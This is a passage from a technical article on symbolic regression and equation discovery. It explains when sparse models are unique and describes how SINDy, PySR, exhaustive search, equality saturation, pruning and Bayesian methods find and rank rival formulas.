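Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out that this is surprising in their review of the field, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. Finding the sparsest model generally means searching through a huge number of combinations, yet if we find a model that fits with fewer than spark/2 terms, we know at once that every other model that fits has more terms.

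Sparsity can make up for a shortage of data. Suppose a library contains the 101 powers 1, x, x², …, x¹⁰⁰, and we have exact measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without a limit on the number of terms, infinitely many polynomials fit. But if the true polynomial has two terms, no other two-term polynomial fits. The difference between them would have at most four terms, so by Descartes' rule of signs it would have at most three positive roots and couldn't be zero at all four points. The four measurements therefore determine which of the 5,050 possible pairs of powers is correct.

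The choice of points matters, though. If we measure at −2, −1, 1 and 2 instead, x⁴ + 4 and 5x², which have at most two terms each, have the same values at all four points. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a library of random numbers with n measurements almost surely has a spark of n + 1, the largest possible when there are more terms than measurements. A library of formulas isn't random, and its terms can coincide at convenient, evenly spaced points.

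Sometimes more data cannot help at all. In the library {1, sin²x, cos²x}, the identity 1 = sin²x + cos²x makes the three columns linearly dependent wherever we measure. Given enough points, any two of the columns are independent, so the spark is 3. One-term models are unique among one-term models, because 2 < 3. Two-term models have no such guarantee, and in fact

2 + sin²x = 3 − cos²x = 3sin²x + 2cos²x

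for every x. These are equivalent expressions and make the same predictions, but someone who read the weights as physical effects would get three different accounts of the system. Deleting cos²x from the library makes the weights unique. The cost is that cos²x itself now takes two terms, 1 − sin²x. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have a similar ambiguity, since a constant can move from one of their one-variable functions to another without changing the sum.

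If there are more measurements than terms and the columns are linearly independent, ordinary least squares gives unique weights even without sparsity. Sparsity may still make the model easier to read or less sensitive to noise.

### Near-duplicates and noise

Computing the spark of a large library is impractical. To guarantee that five-term models from a library of 100 terms are unique, we would have to check about 17 trillion sets of ten columns. Mutual coherence is much easier to compute because it compares columns only in pairs. For columns a_i and a_j, it is the largest value of

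|a_i · a_j| / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖).

Coherence, written μ, is 0 if all the columns are perpendicular and 1 if two of them are proportional. It gives a lower limit on the spark:

spark(Θ) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

To see why, scale all columns to length one and suppose that a weighted sum of s of them is zero. The other s − 1 columns must cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it along its direction, so (s − 1)μ must be at least 1. If the coherence μ is 0.1, the spark is at least 11 and every model of up to five terms is unique. Bruckstein and colleagues add that when coherence is low and the true model is sparse enough, fast methods such as minimising the sum of the absolute weights are certain to find it.

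Libraries of formulas tend to have high coherence. Between −1 and 1, the columns for x and sin x have a coherence of about 0.999, so the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only for one-term models. The bound can be much stricter than necessary for exact data. The columns for x⁹⁹ and x¹⁰⁰ at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are almost proportional, but two-term models were still unique at those points.

With noisy data, the pessimism is often justified. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) explain in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that searching for sparse models is in general unstable under noise, but that stable recovery is possible if the model is sparse enough and the library has a favourable structure.

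A short calculation shows what "stable" means. Suppose that we accept any k-term model whose predictions lie within a distance δ of the measurements. Two accepted models can then differ by up to 2δ in their predictions. Let σ be a number such that

‖Θd‖ ≥ σ‖d‖

for every list of weights d with at most 2k nonzero entries. The weights of the two models can differ by at most 2δ/σ. For exact data, any σ above zero guarantees uniqueness. For noisy data, the size of σ matters, because a true term with a weight below 2δ/σ might be missing from an equally acceptable model.

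The terms x and sin x show how quickly the guarantee weakens. Between −1 and 1, the closest multiple of sin x differs from x by only 4.6% of the size of x. Measurements with errors half that large could lie midway between the two curves, giving no reason to prefer either.

Differential equations are harder still, because researchers usually measure u and have to estimate u_x and u_xx from differences between neighbouring measurements. *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) analyses the two errors this causes. Closer spacing makes the approximation to the slope more accurate but also magnifies the noise, since a small error divided by a small distance can be large.

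Even without noise, estimated derivatives can hide an ambiguity. Scholl and colleagues test for linear dependence by calculating the smallest singular value of the table of quantities, which is zero exactly when the columns are dependent. For u = e^(x−3t) this value should have been zero, but with a simple derivative estimate it was 10. They therefore repeat the calculation with increasingly accurate estimates and check whether the value falls exponentially towards zero.

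Hauger and colleagues instead divide the smallest singular value by the largest and calculate how far noise could have moved this ratio. Their test then classifies the law as unique or ambiguous, or the data as inconclusive. They tried it on simulated data, with noise scaled to the strength of the signal. For linear laws, the test identified ambiguous cases up to a noise level of about 10⁻⁵ when the derivative estimates were accurate enough, and it did not fail on unique cases until 10⁻¹. The version based on the Jacobian needs further derivatives and is more sensitive to noise. It identified ambiguous cases only up to 10⁻⁹ and unique ones up to 10⁻⁶.

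The difference arises because ambiguity corresponds to a value of exactly zero, which the slightest noise disturbs, while a clearly positive value stays positive. Few real measurements have errors close to one part in a billion, so the Jacobian test will rarely be able to detect that a law is ambiguous. Hauger and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a flaw in the method, since with enough noise the question has no answer. Their thresholds also depend on constants that users must estimate from the same noisy data.

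### Unique within the wrong class

All of these guarantees assume that the class contains a model that fits. They show that at most one model in the class fits, but they don't show that the class includes the true model.

Suppose the data come from sin x at twenty points between −1 and 1, with errors of about 0.01, and we allow only cubic polynomials. The columns for 1, x, x² and x³ are linearly independent, so there is exactly one best-fitting cubic. It will be close to x − x³/6, which stays within 0.0082 of sin x on this interval. The model is unique, short and accurate to within the noise, but it is wrong. At x = 3, x − x³/6 is −1.5, while sin x is about 0.14. At x = 10, it is about −157, while sin x is about −0.54.

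If we added sin x to the library, the class would contain the right answer, but the columns would be so similar over this interval that we might not be able to identify it from noisy data. A measurement at x = 3 would distinguish these two candidates. We can tell whether a class is too narrow only by using an argument from outside the data or data of a new kind.

McCormick (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers who claim to have discovered a mechanism should state the "identifying structure" that supports the claim. This structure consists of restrictions on the mechanism, restrictions on how the measurements relate to it, and a way of collecting data that distinguishes competing mechanisms. In the wave example, these could be the three-term library, the assumption that the instrument records u itself, and data from humps of two heights.

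The assumption about measurement is easy to overlook. If a population s grows according to ds/dt = s, its logarithm z satisfies dz/dt = 1. An instrument with a logarithmic scale would therefore lead us to a different formula for the same growth. McCormick proves that even noise-free measurements alone cannot determine the scale of a hidden quantity in this sense.

He also shows that a larger sample of the same kind cannot resolve an ambiguity. Suppose two mechanisms produce data with exactly the same probabilities but give different answers to some question. Any method of answering it from the data gives each answer with the same probability under both mechanisms, so its chances of being right under the first and under the second add up to at most 100%. The method is therefore wrong at least half the time under at least one of them, whatever the size of the sample.

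McCormick illustrates this with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. Crossing two hybrid plants with round, yellow peas gives round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inherited factors predicts this ratio, but so does a model made of two weighted coin tosses, one for shape and one for colour, each with a ¾ chance of the dominant trait regardless of the parents. If a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled-green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coin model still predicts 9:3:3:1.

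McCormick also trained 60 small neural networks on the simulated data and tested them on this second cross. Networks trained only on the first kind of cross gave round-yellow offspring an average probability of nearly one half, instead of one quarter. Networks trained on several labelled crosses came close to the right answer. Among networks that predicted about equally well, the average disagreement fell from 0.095 in the first group to 0.029 in the second. This is unsurprising, since the second group's training data included the cross being tested. But training the first group on more offspring from the original cross would not have supplied the missing information, however many were added.

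McCormick accepts that a preference for simple models often helps pick out the right mechanism, but he treats it as one more identifying assumption. Researchers who rely on it should say how they measure simplicity, which alternatives would remain without it, and what observation would count against their choice. He regards symbolic regression and SINDy as good examples by this standard because they combine flexible models with explicit restrictions, which others can see and challenge in the operator set or the library. The trigonometric library shows why researchers also need to state their measure of simplicity, since counting terms cannot choose between 2 + sin²x and 3 − cos²x, which both have two.

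As with circuits, a unique model isn't always necessary. McCormick calls a question identified if all the mechanisms compatible with the data and assumptions give the same answer. Both u_t = −c·u_x and the Korteweg–De Vries equation fit a recording of one hump, and both correctly predict when that hump will reach the shore of a long, uniform channel. For a hump twice as tall, the first equation predicts the same speed and the second predicts double.

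## How is a formula found, and how many rivals remain?

The conditions in the previous section concern what the data could determine. A program still has to find the model, and it can fail even when only one model fits. SINDy searches a library of terms and PySR searches freely composed formulas, using very different methods.

### SINDy: fit, delete, refit

Suppose a population x grows at the rate dx/dt = x − x², so that it levels off at 1. We have five measurements of x and its rate of change, with errors of up to 0.02 in the rate:

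| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dx/dt | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −2 |
| Measured dx/dt | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.73 | −2.02 |

Brunton and colleagues give a short recipe for finding the equation. With the library {1, x, x², x³}, it goes like this:

1. Build the table Θ of the library terms. Its row for x = 2 is (1, 2, 4, 8).
2. Fit all four weights by least squares. The result is 0.020 + 0.864x − 0.809x² − 0.067x³.
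3. Set every weight whose size is below a cutoff λ to zero. With λ = 0.1, the terms 1 and x³ disappear.
4. Fit the remaining weights again. The result is 1.024x − 1.015x².
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more weights fall below the cutoff. Both weights are now well above 0.1, so the search is over.

The second fit also makes the weights more accurate. In the first fit, the weights of x and x² were wrong by 14% and 19%, because x³ accounted for part of the curve. In the second fit, they were within 3% of the true values.

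The formula SINDy finds depends on the cutoff, λ. With λ = 0.05, SINDy deletes only the constant, and the refit gives 0.923x − 0.860x² − 0.053x³, where the weight on x³ is just above the cutoff in size. With λ = 0.85, the first round deletes x², although its true weight is −1. The best fit using x alone is then −0.67x, whose weight is also below the cutoff in size, so SINDy deletes that term too and none remain. SINDy never restores a deleted term, so it cannot undo a wrong deletion. Brunton and colleagues recommend choosing λ by testing the resulting models on data not used in the fit.

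The cutoff also depends on the units. If we counted the same population in units a hundred times smaller (X = 100x), the law would be dX/dt = X − 0.01X², and a cutoff of 0.1 would delete the second term. Users therefore need to put the terms on comparable scales before applying the cutoff.

SINDy is fast because it needs only a handful of least-squares fits, even though a library of 100 terms has about 10³⁰ subsets. But it returns only one model for each cutoff and doesn't list the rivals. If the columns of the library are linearly dependent, even the first fit has infinitely many solutions, and the software picks one by a numerical convention.

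### PySR: evolving a population of formulas

PySR lets operators nest, so it has no fixed list of terms to weigh. Instead, it evolves populations of formulas, by default 31 of them with 27 formulas each, according to PySR's *API Reference*. Each population changes through a long series of small steps:

1. PySR draws 15 formulas from the population at random and holds a tournament. The best of them wins with a probability of 98.2%, and otherwise the win usually goes to the runner-up. A low error helps a formula to win, but formulas of an already common size have a handicap, which keeps the population from filling up with formulas of one size.
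2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy. In about 2.6% of cases it instead crosses two winners, swapping a branch of one with a branch of the other.
3. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.

A mutation can add or delete a node, change an operator, or regroup the tree. Regrouping can turn x + (y × z) into (x + y) × z, and it makes up about half of all mutations under the default settings. PySR can turn x·x − x into x·x − cos x with one mutation, by inserting a cosine above the last x. It can also produce x·x − cos x by crossing x·x + 0.3 with x − cos x. Swapping the x·x in one with the first x in the other gives x + 0.3 and x·x − cos x.

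From time to time, PySR simplifies the formulas with a few algebraic rules and fits their constants. Without this fitting, a formula with a good form could lose its tournaments because of a bad constant. For example, x·x − 3 fits the five measurements of x² − cos x in the first section badly, but fitting changes the 3 to 0.25, which gives the five-node formula on the Pareto front. PySR fits constants with BFGS, which follows the slope of the error downhill, and restarts it from different values in case it stops at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

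The populations evolve separately but occasionally exchange formulas. PySR also keeps the best formula found so far at each complexity in a "hall of fame" and copies some of these back into the populations. By default, it runs for 100 iterations, each with many tournaments, and limits each formula to 30 nodes.

### Picking one formula from the front

A search of this kind ends with a whole table of formulas. To recommend one, PySR gives each formula a score, the drop in the logarithm of the loss (here the mean squared error) for each added unit of complexity:

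score = (ln L₁ − ln L₂) / (C₂ − C₁),

where L₂ and C₂ are the loss and complexity of the formula itself, and L₁ and C₁ are those of the next simpler formula on the front. Suppose the search has returned these four:

| Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The formula of complexity 5 has the best score because its two extra nodes reduce the loss by a factor of fifty. The score is a numerical way to find the elbow in the curve of loss against complexity.

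PySR's current default chooses the formula with the highest score only from those whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front. The limit here is 0.0135, so the formulas of complexity 5 and 9 both qualify, and PySR still chooses the one of complexity 5. But if the largest formula had a loss of 0.005, the limit would be 0.0075, and PySR would choose the formula of complexity 9 even though its score would be only 0.17.

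A small improvement in the most complex formula, which is also the one most likely to be fitting noise, can therefore change the recommendation. Users can turn the condition off or select by accuracy alone. PySR's *Features and Options* explains how to get the full table of formulas with their losses and complexities, which is more informative than the single recommended formula.

### Why two runs can disagree

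No known method finds the best formula quickly in every case, and there probably isn't one. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) prove that a fast method for symbolic regression would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

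Their proof starts from a puzzle that mathematicians already know to be hard. The puzzle is to decide whether given whole numbers, each used as often as we like, can add up to a target. With 6, 9 and 20, we can reach 44 as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20, but we can't reach 43. The proof turns this into symbolic regression by treating the numbers as the inputs of a single measurement and the target as its output, with addition as the only operator. For inputs x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20 and output 44, the formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ has zero error. If the output were 43, no formula would have zero error. Anyone who could always find the formula with the lowest error could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

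The problem remains hard even when formulas may contain constants. A formula with a free constant c could fit the single measurement trivially, so Virgolin and Pissis add a second measurement in which all the inputs and the output are 0. An exact fit then forces c to be 0, which restores the original puzzle. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) calls their proof limited but reaches the same conclusion through the problem of finding the lowest-weight tree in a graph.

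The theorem concerns the worst case of finding the formula with the lowest training error, with no penalty for length. It explains why fast programs like PySR come without a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that a formula as short as Coulomb's law is hard to find. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes the chance that a traditional search misses any given good function as unknown and likely significant.

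When two runs return different formulas, the reason is therefore unclear. The formulas may be equivalent, they may be rival functions that fit the data about equally well, or one or both runs may have missed a better formula. If the formulas are equally short but one is clearly more accurate, the run that returned the less accurate one missed a better formula. If they are equally good, a third formula may still be better than both.

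Even when runs agree on a formula, they may all have missed the same rivals. PySR can repeat a run exactly if the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing, but that only makes the result reproducible. We can separate a search's failures from real ambiguity in the data only if the search covers every candidate.

### Trying every formula

An exhaustive search is possible if the formulas are short enough and the program skips duplicates. Evolutionary searches can return very different formulas for the same data, which is a problem in industrial uses such as controlling production plants. In *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search*, Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues (2021) wanted a dependable method for such uses.

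They prevent many duplicates with a grammar, a set of rules for building formulas, that allows only one side of each algebraic identity. For example, the grammar can produce xy + xz but not x(y + z), and eˣeʸ but not e^(x+y). It also forbids nesting one nonlinear function, such as sine or logarithm, inside another, which removes some functions that aren't duplicates.

A grammar can't easily prevent duplicates such as xy and yx, so the program sorts the parts of every sum and product into a standard order, merges redundant constants so that c₁x + c₂x becomes c₃x, and then computes a hash of each formula. When several formulas share a hash, the program treats them as one and fits only the first. Removing duplicates and limiting how many times variables may appear leaves a finite list. Kammerer and colleagues found the method competitive with evolutionary search on many noiseless problems.

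*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) measures how much of the search space is duplicates. It covers functions of one variable with at most ten nodes, built from eight symbols: x, a free constant, the reciprocal, +, −, ×, ÷ and powers. The program first lists the possible tree shapes, then fills in the symbols. For example, with four nodes, only four of the 81 possible arrangements of one-input operators, two-input operators and leaves form a valid tree.

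| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Naive estimate of symbol strings | about 168 million |
| Valid trees | 5.2 million |
| Unique functions | 134,234 |
| Unique functions with constants to fit | 119,861 |

The naive estimate looks too low, since eight symbols can already form more than a billion strings of exactly ten symbols, but the other counts don't depend on it. On average, each unique function appeared as about 39 trees.

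Some of these duplicates are equivalent expressions, such as a polynomial in factorised and expanded form. Others become equivalent only once we fit the constants, so fitting both versions would waste time. For example, θ₀ + θ₁x and θ₁ + θ₀x describe the same straight lines with the labels exchanged. The formulas e^θ·x and θ²·x need different values of θ to produce the same slope, but they fit any data equally well (except when the slope is exactly zero, which e^θ can only approach).

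Each remaining "function" is a family of functions. For example, θ/x stands for every multiple of 1/x. The families can overlap, as when x + θ₀ is a special case of θ₁x + θ₀. Listing them makes it possible to find the true Pareto front for the chosen symbols and size, if the program finds the best constants for each one. To make this likely, Bartlett and colleagues fit each function up to thirty times from random starting values.

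They applied the method to the expansion of the universe, using measurements from supernovae and from "cosmic chronometers", astronomical objects used as clocks. The standard account is the Friedmann equation, which relates the rate of expansion to what the universe contains. About 40 of the functions scored better than this equation on a measure that combines accuracy and simplicity.

The search was exhaustive, so the ambiguity cannot come from candidates the search happened to miss. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that these measurements alone, which cover only the relatively nearby universe, do not single out the Friedmann equation. This does not show that the equation is wrong, since it follows from general relativity, which has plenty of other evidence behind it. Desmond reports that many functions also did better than the usual ones for gravity in galaxies and for the field that may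 have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe.

Removing duplicates greatly reduced the number of candidates but did not eliminate the rival functions. It also quickly becomes impractical as operators are added. By a direct count, adding just one single-input operator, such as sine, to the eight symbols would nearly quadruple the number of valid trees with up to ten nodes.

### Storing all rewrites of a formula

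Ordinary simplification replaces one expression with another, so an early rewrite may destroy the pattern that a later, more useful rule needs. Equality saturation, a technique from compiler design, avoids this by adding each new form while keeping the old ones.

de França and Kronberger (2025), in *rEGGression*, illustrate it with the expression (2/x)(x + x). The program stores the expression in an e-graph, a graph that groups equivalent expressions into classes. It then looks for parts that match its rules, adds the rewritten versions, and merges the classes that it now knows to be equal. The rule α + α = 2α puts 2x in the same class as x + x, while another rule turns (2/x)(x + x) into 2·((x + x)/x). If the program also has a rule for cancelling common factors, it can combine these results and find that the whole expression equals 4 wherever x is not zero.

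The program repeats these steps until no rule adds anything new, which is the "saturation" in the name, or time runs out. It often cannot reach saturation, because some rules can produce new forms forever. It may then fail to detect that two expressions are equivalent, but it won't merge two different functions if its rules are sound.

A formula with ten separate parts, each with two forms, can be written in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The graph saves space by storing the twenty forms of the parts instead of the 1,024 complete formulas. The program can then read off the shortest version.

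Grouping equivalent expressions into classes does not rule out any rival functions, since every expression in a class makes the same predictions. It can also hide rival mechanisms. For example, an e-graph given the rules of logic would put the two earlier accounts of XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", in the same class.

De França and Kronberger used equality saturation to study evolved formulas, and report that many leading programs tend to produce formulas with redundant constants. In θ₁θ₂x, for example, the data can determine only the product θ₁θ₂, so 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same predictions. Anyone who interpreted θ₁ as a physical quantity would be interpreting an arbitrary number. The extra constants also make it harder for the fitting method to find the best values.

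### Pruning parts that the data don't need

Other parts of a formula may be algebraically necessary yet contribute nothing to the fit. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these parts, Fisher-geometric pruning, which looks for constants it can eliminate from a finished formula. Unlike equality saturation, it may change the function.

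The method relies on two measures. One is sensitivity, or how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the constants. The Fisher information matrix records this for all the constants together:

I = (1/σ̂²) Σⱼ JⱼJⱼᵀ.

Here Jⱼ lists the rates at which the prediction for measurement j changes with each constant, and σ̂² is the mean squared error of the fit. For θ₁θ₂x with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 3, the list is (3x, 2x). If we increase θ₁ by 2ε and decrease θ₂ by 3ε, where ε is tiny, the effects on the prediction cancel. The matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of zero, which indicates a redundant constant. We can set θ₂ to 1 and the formula can still express the same functions.

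The other measure is how far a fitted constant lies from a value that would simplify the formula. For the value zero, it is

d² = θ̂² / Var(θ̂),

the square of the number of standard errors between the fitted constant θ̂ and zero. Guidetti and colleagues consider removing the constant if d² is below 16, which means that it lies within four standard errors of zero.

Neither measure can replace the other. In the formula x + θe^(10x), with x between 0 and 1, changing θ by 0.001 changes the prediction at x = 1 by 22, so the formula is very sensitive to θ. Yet if the fit gives θ = 0.00001 with a standard error of the same size, the data are consistent with θ = 0 and the term can probably be dropped. With the same standard error but θ = 0.001, the term is essential, even though a simple cutoff on coefficient size, like SINDy's, would delete it.

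Besides setting constants to zero, the method tries letting them go to infinity. If a formula contains e^(−θx), with x positive and θ very large, the term is practically zero. Letting θ go to infinity deletes it, whereas setting θ to zero would turn it into 1. Setting two constants equal can also simplify a formula, as when θ₁x + θ₂y becomes θ(x + y).

These calculations only suggest changes, which the program then tests. For each suggestion, it rewrites the formula, refits the remaining constants and cross-validates the result by repeatedly fitting the formula to part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. It accepts a change only if this error rises by no more than 10%. When cross-validation cannot separate the suggestions, the program chooses by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and fewer constants.

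Guidetti and colleagues tried the method on deliberately oversized formulas. When the formula contained the true function, the method recovered that function without surplus constants in 47% of runs on average, compared with 15% for a version that could only set constants to zero. Both versions kept a formula that could express the true function in 74% of runs, so the zero-only version usually failed by leaving redundant parts.

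They then pruned complete Pareto fronts from six evolutionary searches on two artificial problems. In five of the six, the typical altered formula became both smaller and more accurate on new data. The share of altered formulas that became more accurate ranged from 49% with 50 measurements to 96% with very noisy data. With 50 measurements, deleting small constants gave the better combination of size and accuracy more often than their method did. It was also slightly ahead on the same problem with 100 measurements, but not with 1,000. Cross-validation may not be reliable enough to judge the proposed changes when there is little data.

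One of their examples shows why a good fit on all the data can mislead. A formula contained a fraction whose denominator came close to zero, which let the curve bend towards individual measurements. The formula had a much better BIC score with the fraction than without it. But the fraction's shape changed whenever the program left out some of the data, and deleting it reduced the cross-validated error from about 2.5 to 0.02.

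Pruning can replace a rival function with a shorter one that predicts about as well. But it accepts changes one at a time and never undoes one, so a different early choice could lead to a different final formula. Guidetti and colleagues do not claim that it finds a unique true expression.

### Choosing among rival functions by description length

If several distinct functions still fit, a program needs a way to rank them. Bartlett and colleagues object that PySR's score has little basis in information theory, and they use minimum description length instead. This favors the formula that would let us send the data to someone else in the fewest bits. We would send the formula, its constants, and the errors that the receiver needs to correct the formula's predictions. A more complex formula takes more bits to send but leaves smaller errors. Constants take more bits if the fit requires them to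 many decimal places.

A simplified calculation shows how this differs from the score. With an operator set of eight symbols, counting variables and constants as symbols, each node costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the earlier example, going from complexity 5 to complexity 9 therefore costs 12 bits, if we ignore the constants. If the errors follow a normal distribution, reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.009 saves

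(N/2) · log₂(0.01/0.009) ≈ 0.076N bits

for N measurements. With 100 measurements, the saving is 7.6 bits and the shorter formula wins. With 1,000 it is 76 bits, and the longer formula wins easily.

PySR's score would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't take the number of measurements into account. Description length does, as it should, because a 10% improvement over 1,000 measurements is much less likely to be luck than the same improvement over a few. But Guidetti and colleagues point out that the usual ways of calculating such penalties assume that the data determine all the constants, which is often untrue of evolved formulas. Removing redundant constants first should make the ranking more trustworthy.

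Description length ranks all the candidate formulas, but a small difference is weak evidence, since one bit corresponds to odds of only two to one.

### Keeping several formulas with their probabilities

The Bayesian approach calculates these odds explicitly. It gives each formula a prior probability, usually higher for simpler formulas, and multiplies it by the probability of the data given that formula. Dividing each product by the sum over all formulas gives the posterior probability. If three formulas had total description lengths of 100, 101 and 110 bits, and there were no other candidates, their posterior probabilities would be about 66.6%, 33.3% and 0.1%.

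*Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (Roy, Dey and colleagues, 2025) argues that a program should report all formulas with substantial probability. It uses a rule called Occam's window, which drops formulas that are much less probable than the best one. If the cutoff were one twentieth of the best formula's probability, the window would keep the first two formulas in the example. The two earlier Bayesian methods used for comparison in the paper normally report a single representative formula, so readers cannot see how close the runner-up was.

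The Bayesian Machine Scientist bases its prior on how often each operator appears in an outside collection of formulas. This helps if the new problem resembles the ones those formulas describe, but Roy and colleagues object that the operator preferences then depend on the collection and don't adapt to the data. Their own method adjusts these preferences to the data, although the user still supplies the operator set.

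Duplicates matter here too, because if the prior gives a probability to each tree, the probability of a function is the sum over all the trees that express it. A function with many equivalent expressions therefore gets extra prior probability that has nothing to do with the evidence, unless the prior compensates for this.

Roy and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true function as the data increase, if formulas built from the chosen operators can approximate that function. They stress that this guarantee applies to predictions, not to finding a unique expression. If the operators cannot approximate the true function, the posterior's predictions end up about as good as those operators allow.

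### Reporting the whole set

Another option is to postpone choosing a formula. De França and Kronberger note that a Pareto front leaves out formulas that are only slightly worse, including some that an expert might prefer. Their program, rEGGression, can load every formula visited by one or more searches into a single e-graph, which the user can then query. For example, a user studying a damped vibration can ask for the most accurate formulas in which an exponential multiplies a cosine, and a user who distrusts a recurring tanh can exclude it.

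The program also lists the sub-expressions that occur most often or in the most accurate formulas. A sub-expression shared by nearly all good formulas from independent runs is more believable than one that occurs only in the best formula. Within a single run, frequency is weak evidence because many of the formulas descend from the same ancestor.

The set of rival formulas is useful even if nobody reduces it to one. As with circuits, the important thing is often whether the formulas agree on the question at hand. Forty functions that match the expansion of the nearby universe may give almost the same rate within the range of the measurements and very different rates far outside it. Any of them would then be safe for predictions within that range, while the spread outside it would show how little the data alone can tell us there, which the best formula by itself would not reveal.

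A set of formulas collected from evolutionary runs can omit good rivals that no run visited. An exhaustive search avoids this problem but is practical only for short formulas. A Bayesian method also relies on a sample when there are too many expression trees to list, so the accuracy of its probabilities depends on how well it explores them.

### How much does the choice depend on the operator set?

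The operator set affects which functions are available and how simple each one appears. With only + and ×, x⁴ is written as x·x·x·x and has seven nodes. If "square" is added as an operator, x⁴ has three. Suppose a rival formula has five nodes with either set and fits the data equally well. A rule that prefers fewer nodes will choose the rival when "square" is unavailable and x⁴ when it is available, although the data haven't changed.

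Bartlett and colleagues deliberately included operators that they could have built from others, such as the reciprocal, which is a power with an exponent of −1. Including it shortens the formulas that use it, so more of them fit within ten nodes. This is reasonable for physics, where reciprocals are common, but it also affects the ranking.

Description length also depends on the operator set. With 32 symbols instead of eight, each node takes five bits instead of three, and the formula of complexity 9 needs about 263 measurements, up from about 158, to have a shorter total description than the formula of complexity 5. With enough data, the difference in fit outweighs the extra bits. But if two functions are nearly indistinguishable over the measured range, the operator set may determine which one is selected, even with a large data set.

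Users can narrow the choice further with knowledge that isn't in the data. PySR can forbid a cosine inside a sine, limit exponents to a single constant or variable, and penalise formulas whose units don't match. Checking units is the easiest to defend, because no correct physical law adds a length to a time. Users usually ban nested sines and cosines because they judge such formulas implausible or hard to read.

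We can test a selected formula by repeating the selection with another reasonable operator set. If we get the same function, perhaps written differently, the choice doesn't depend on one particular list of operators. If we get a different function with about the same error, the first was selected because of how we counted complexity, and we can decide between the two only with new measurements where their predictions differ.

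## How are known operators built into neural networks?

A neural network made of known operators learns a formula's structure and constants at the same time, whereas PySR changes the structure in one step and fits the constants in another. The network's designer includes more operators than any likely formula needs, and training adjusts the weights that connect them. Operators whose weights end up at zero drop out, and the rest make up the formula.

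Equation learners, the strictest of these networks, fix the function each unit computes. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) learn their functions from the data and fix only the operation that combines them, which is addition. Additive models also learn their functions, but add them only once.

### Networks whose units are operators

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, introduced the equation learner, which *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes as probably the first work in this direction. Each layer takes the outputs y of the previous layer and computes weighted sums of them,

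z = Wy + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. It then applies a fixed function to each sum, or multiplies two sums together. With one unit of each kind, the layer's output is

(z₁, sin z₂, cos z₃, z₄ · z₅).

The original design also has sigmoid units, which training usually switched off. The last layer is a plain weighted sum.

One hidden layer is enough to compute x² − cos x. The weights set z₃, z₄ and z₅ to x, so the layer produces cos x and x·x, and the last layer adds them with weights −1 and 1. All other weights are zero, so we can read the formula by writing out the remaining terms.

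Different weights can still give the same formula. For example, we can double z₄ and halve z₅, or replace −sin z with sin(−z), as Martius and Lampert's network did when it learned the motion of a pendulum. These differences are harmless, like the symmetries of ReLU networks.

The training has three phases:

1. For the first quarter of training, the network only minimises its error. A sparsity penalty at this stage would tend to trap weights at zero when they need to change sign.
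2. For the next 70%, L1 regularisation pushes many of the weights towards zero.
3. For the last 5%, the penalty is off, but every weight smaller than 0.001 in size stays at zero.

The third phase does the same job as the refit in SINDy. The penalty shrinks even the weights it doesn't eliminate, and removing it allows them to return to their best values.

Martius and Lampert train many networks with different sizes and penalties, rank them by error on held-out data and by number of active hidden units, and select the network with the best combined rank. Two of their test formulas show how this selection can go wrong. For both formulas, they used 10,000 points with inputs between −1 and 1 and noise of about 0.01.

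When Martius and Lampert trained a network on data from the formula ⅓[(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄], nine runs out of ten settled on an approximation that used x₁ cos(βx₁) in place of the sine. The correct formula was sparser, so the selection rule should have chosen it if a run had found it. When they removed cosine from the operator set, training always found the correct formula. A sine unit can compute any cosine, because cos z = sin(z + π/2), so removing cosine hardly changed which functions the network could express. It helped mainly because training no longer tended to get stuck on the approximation.

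With ⅓[sin(πx₁) + x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²], the selection rule was at fault. The product of x₂ and the cosine requires a second hidden layer, but the selected network had only one. It used two waves with slightly different phases. If θ stands for 2πx₁ + π/4, then

[sin(θ + 0.41x₂) − sin(θ − 0.41x₂)] / 0.82 = cos θ · sin(0.41x₂) / 0.41,

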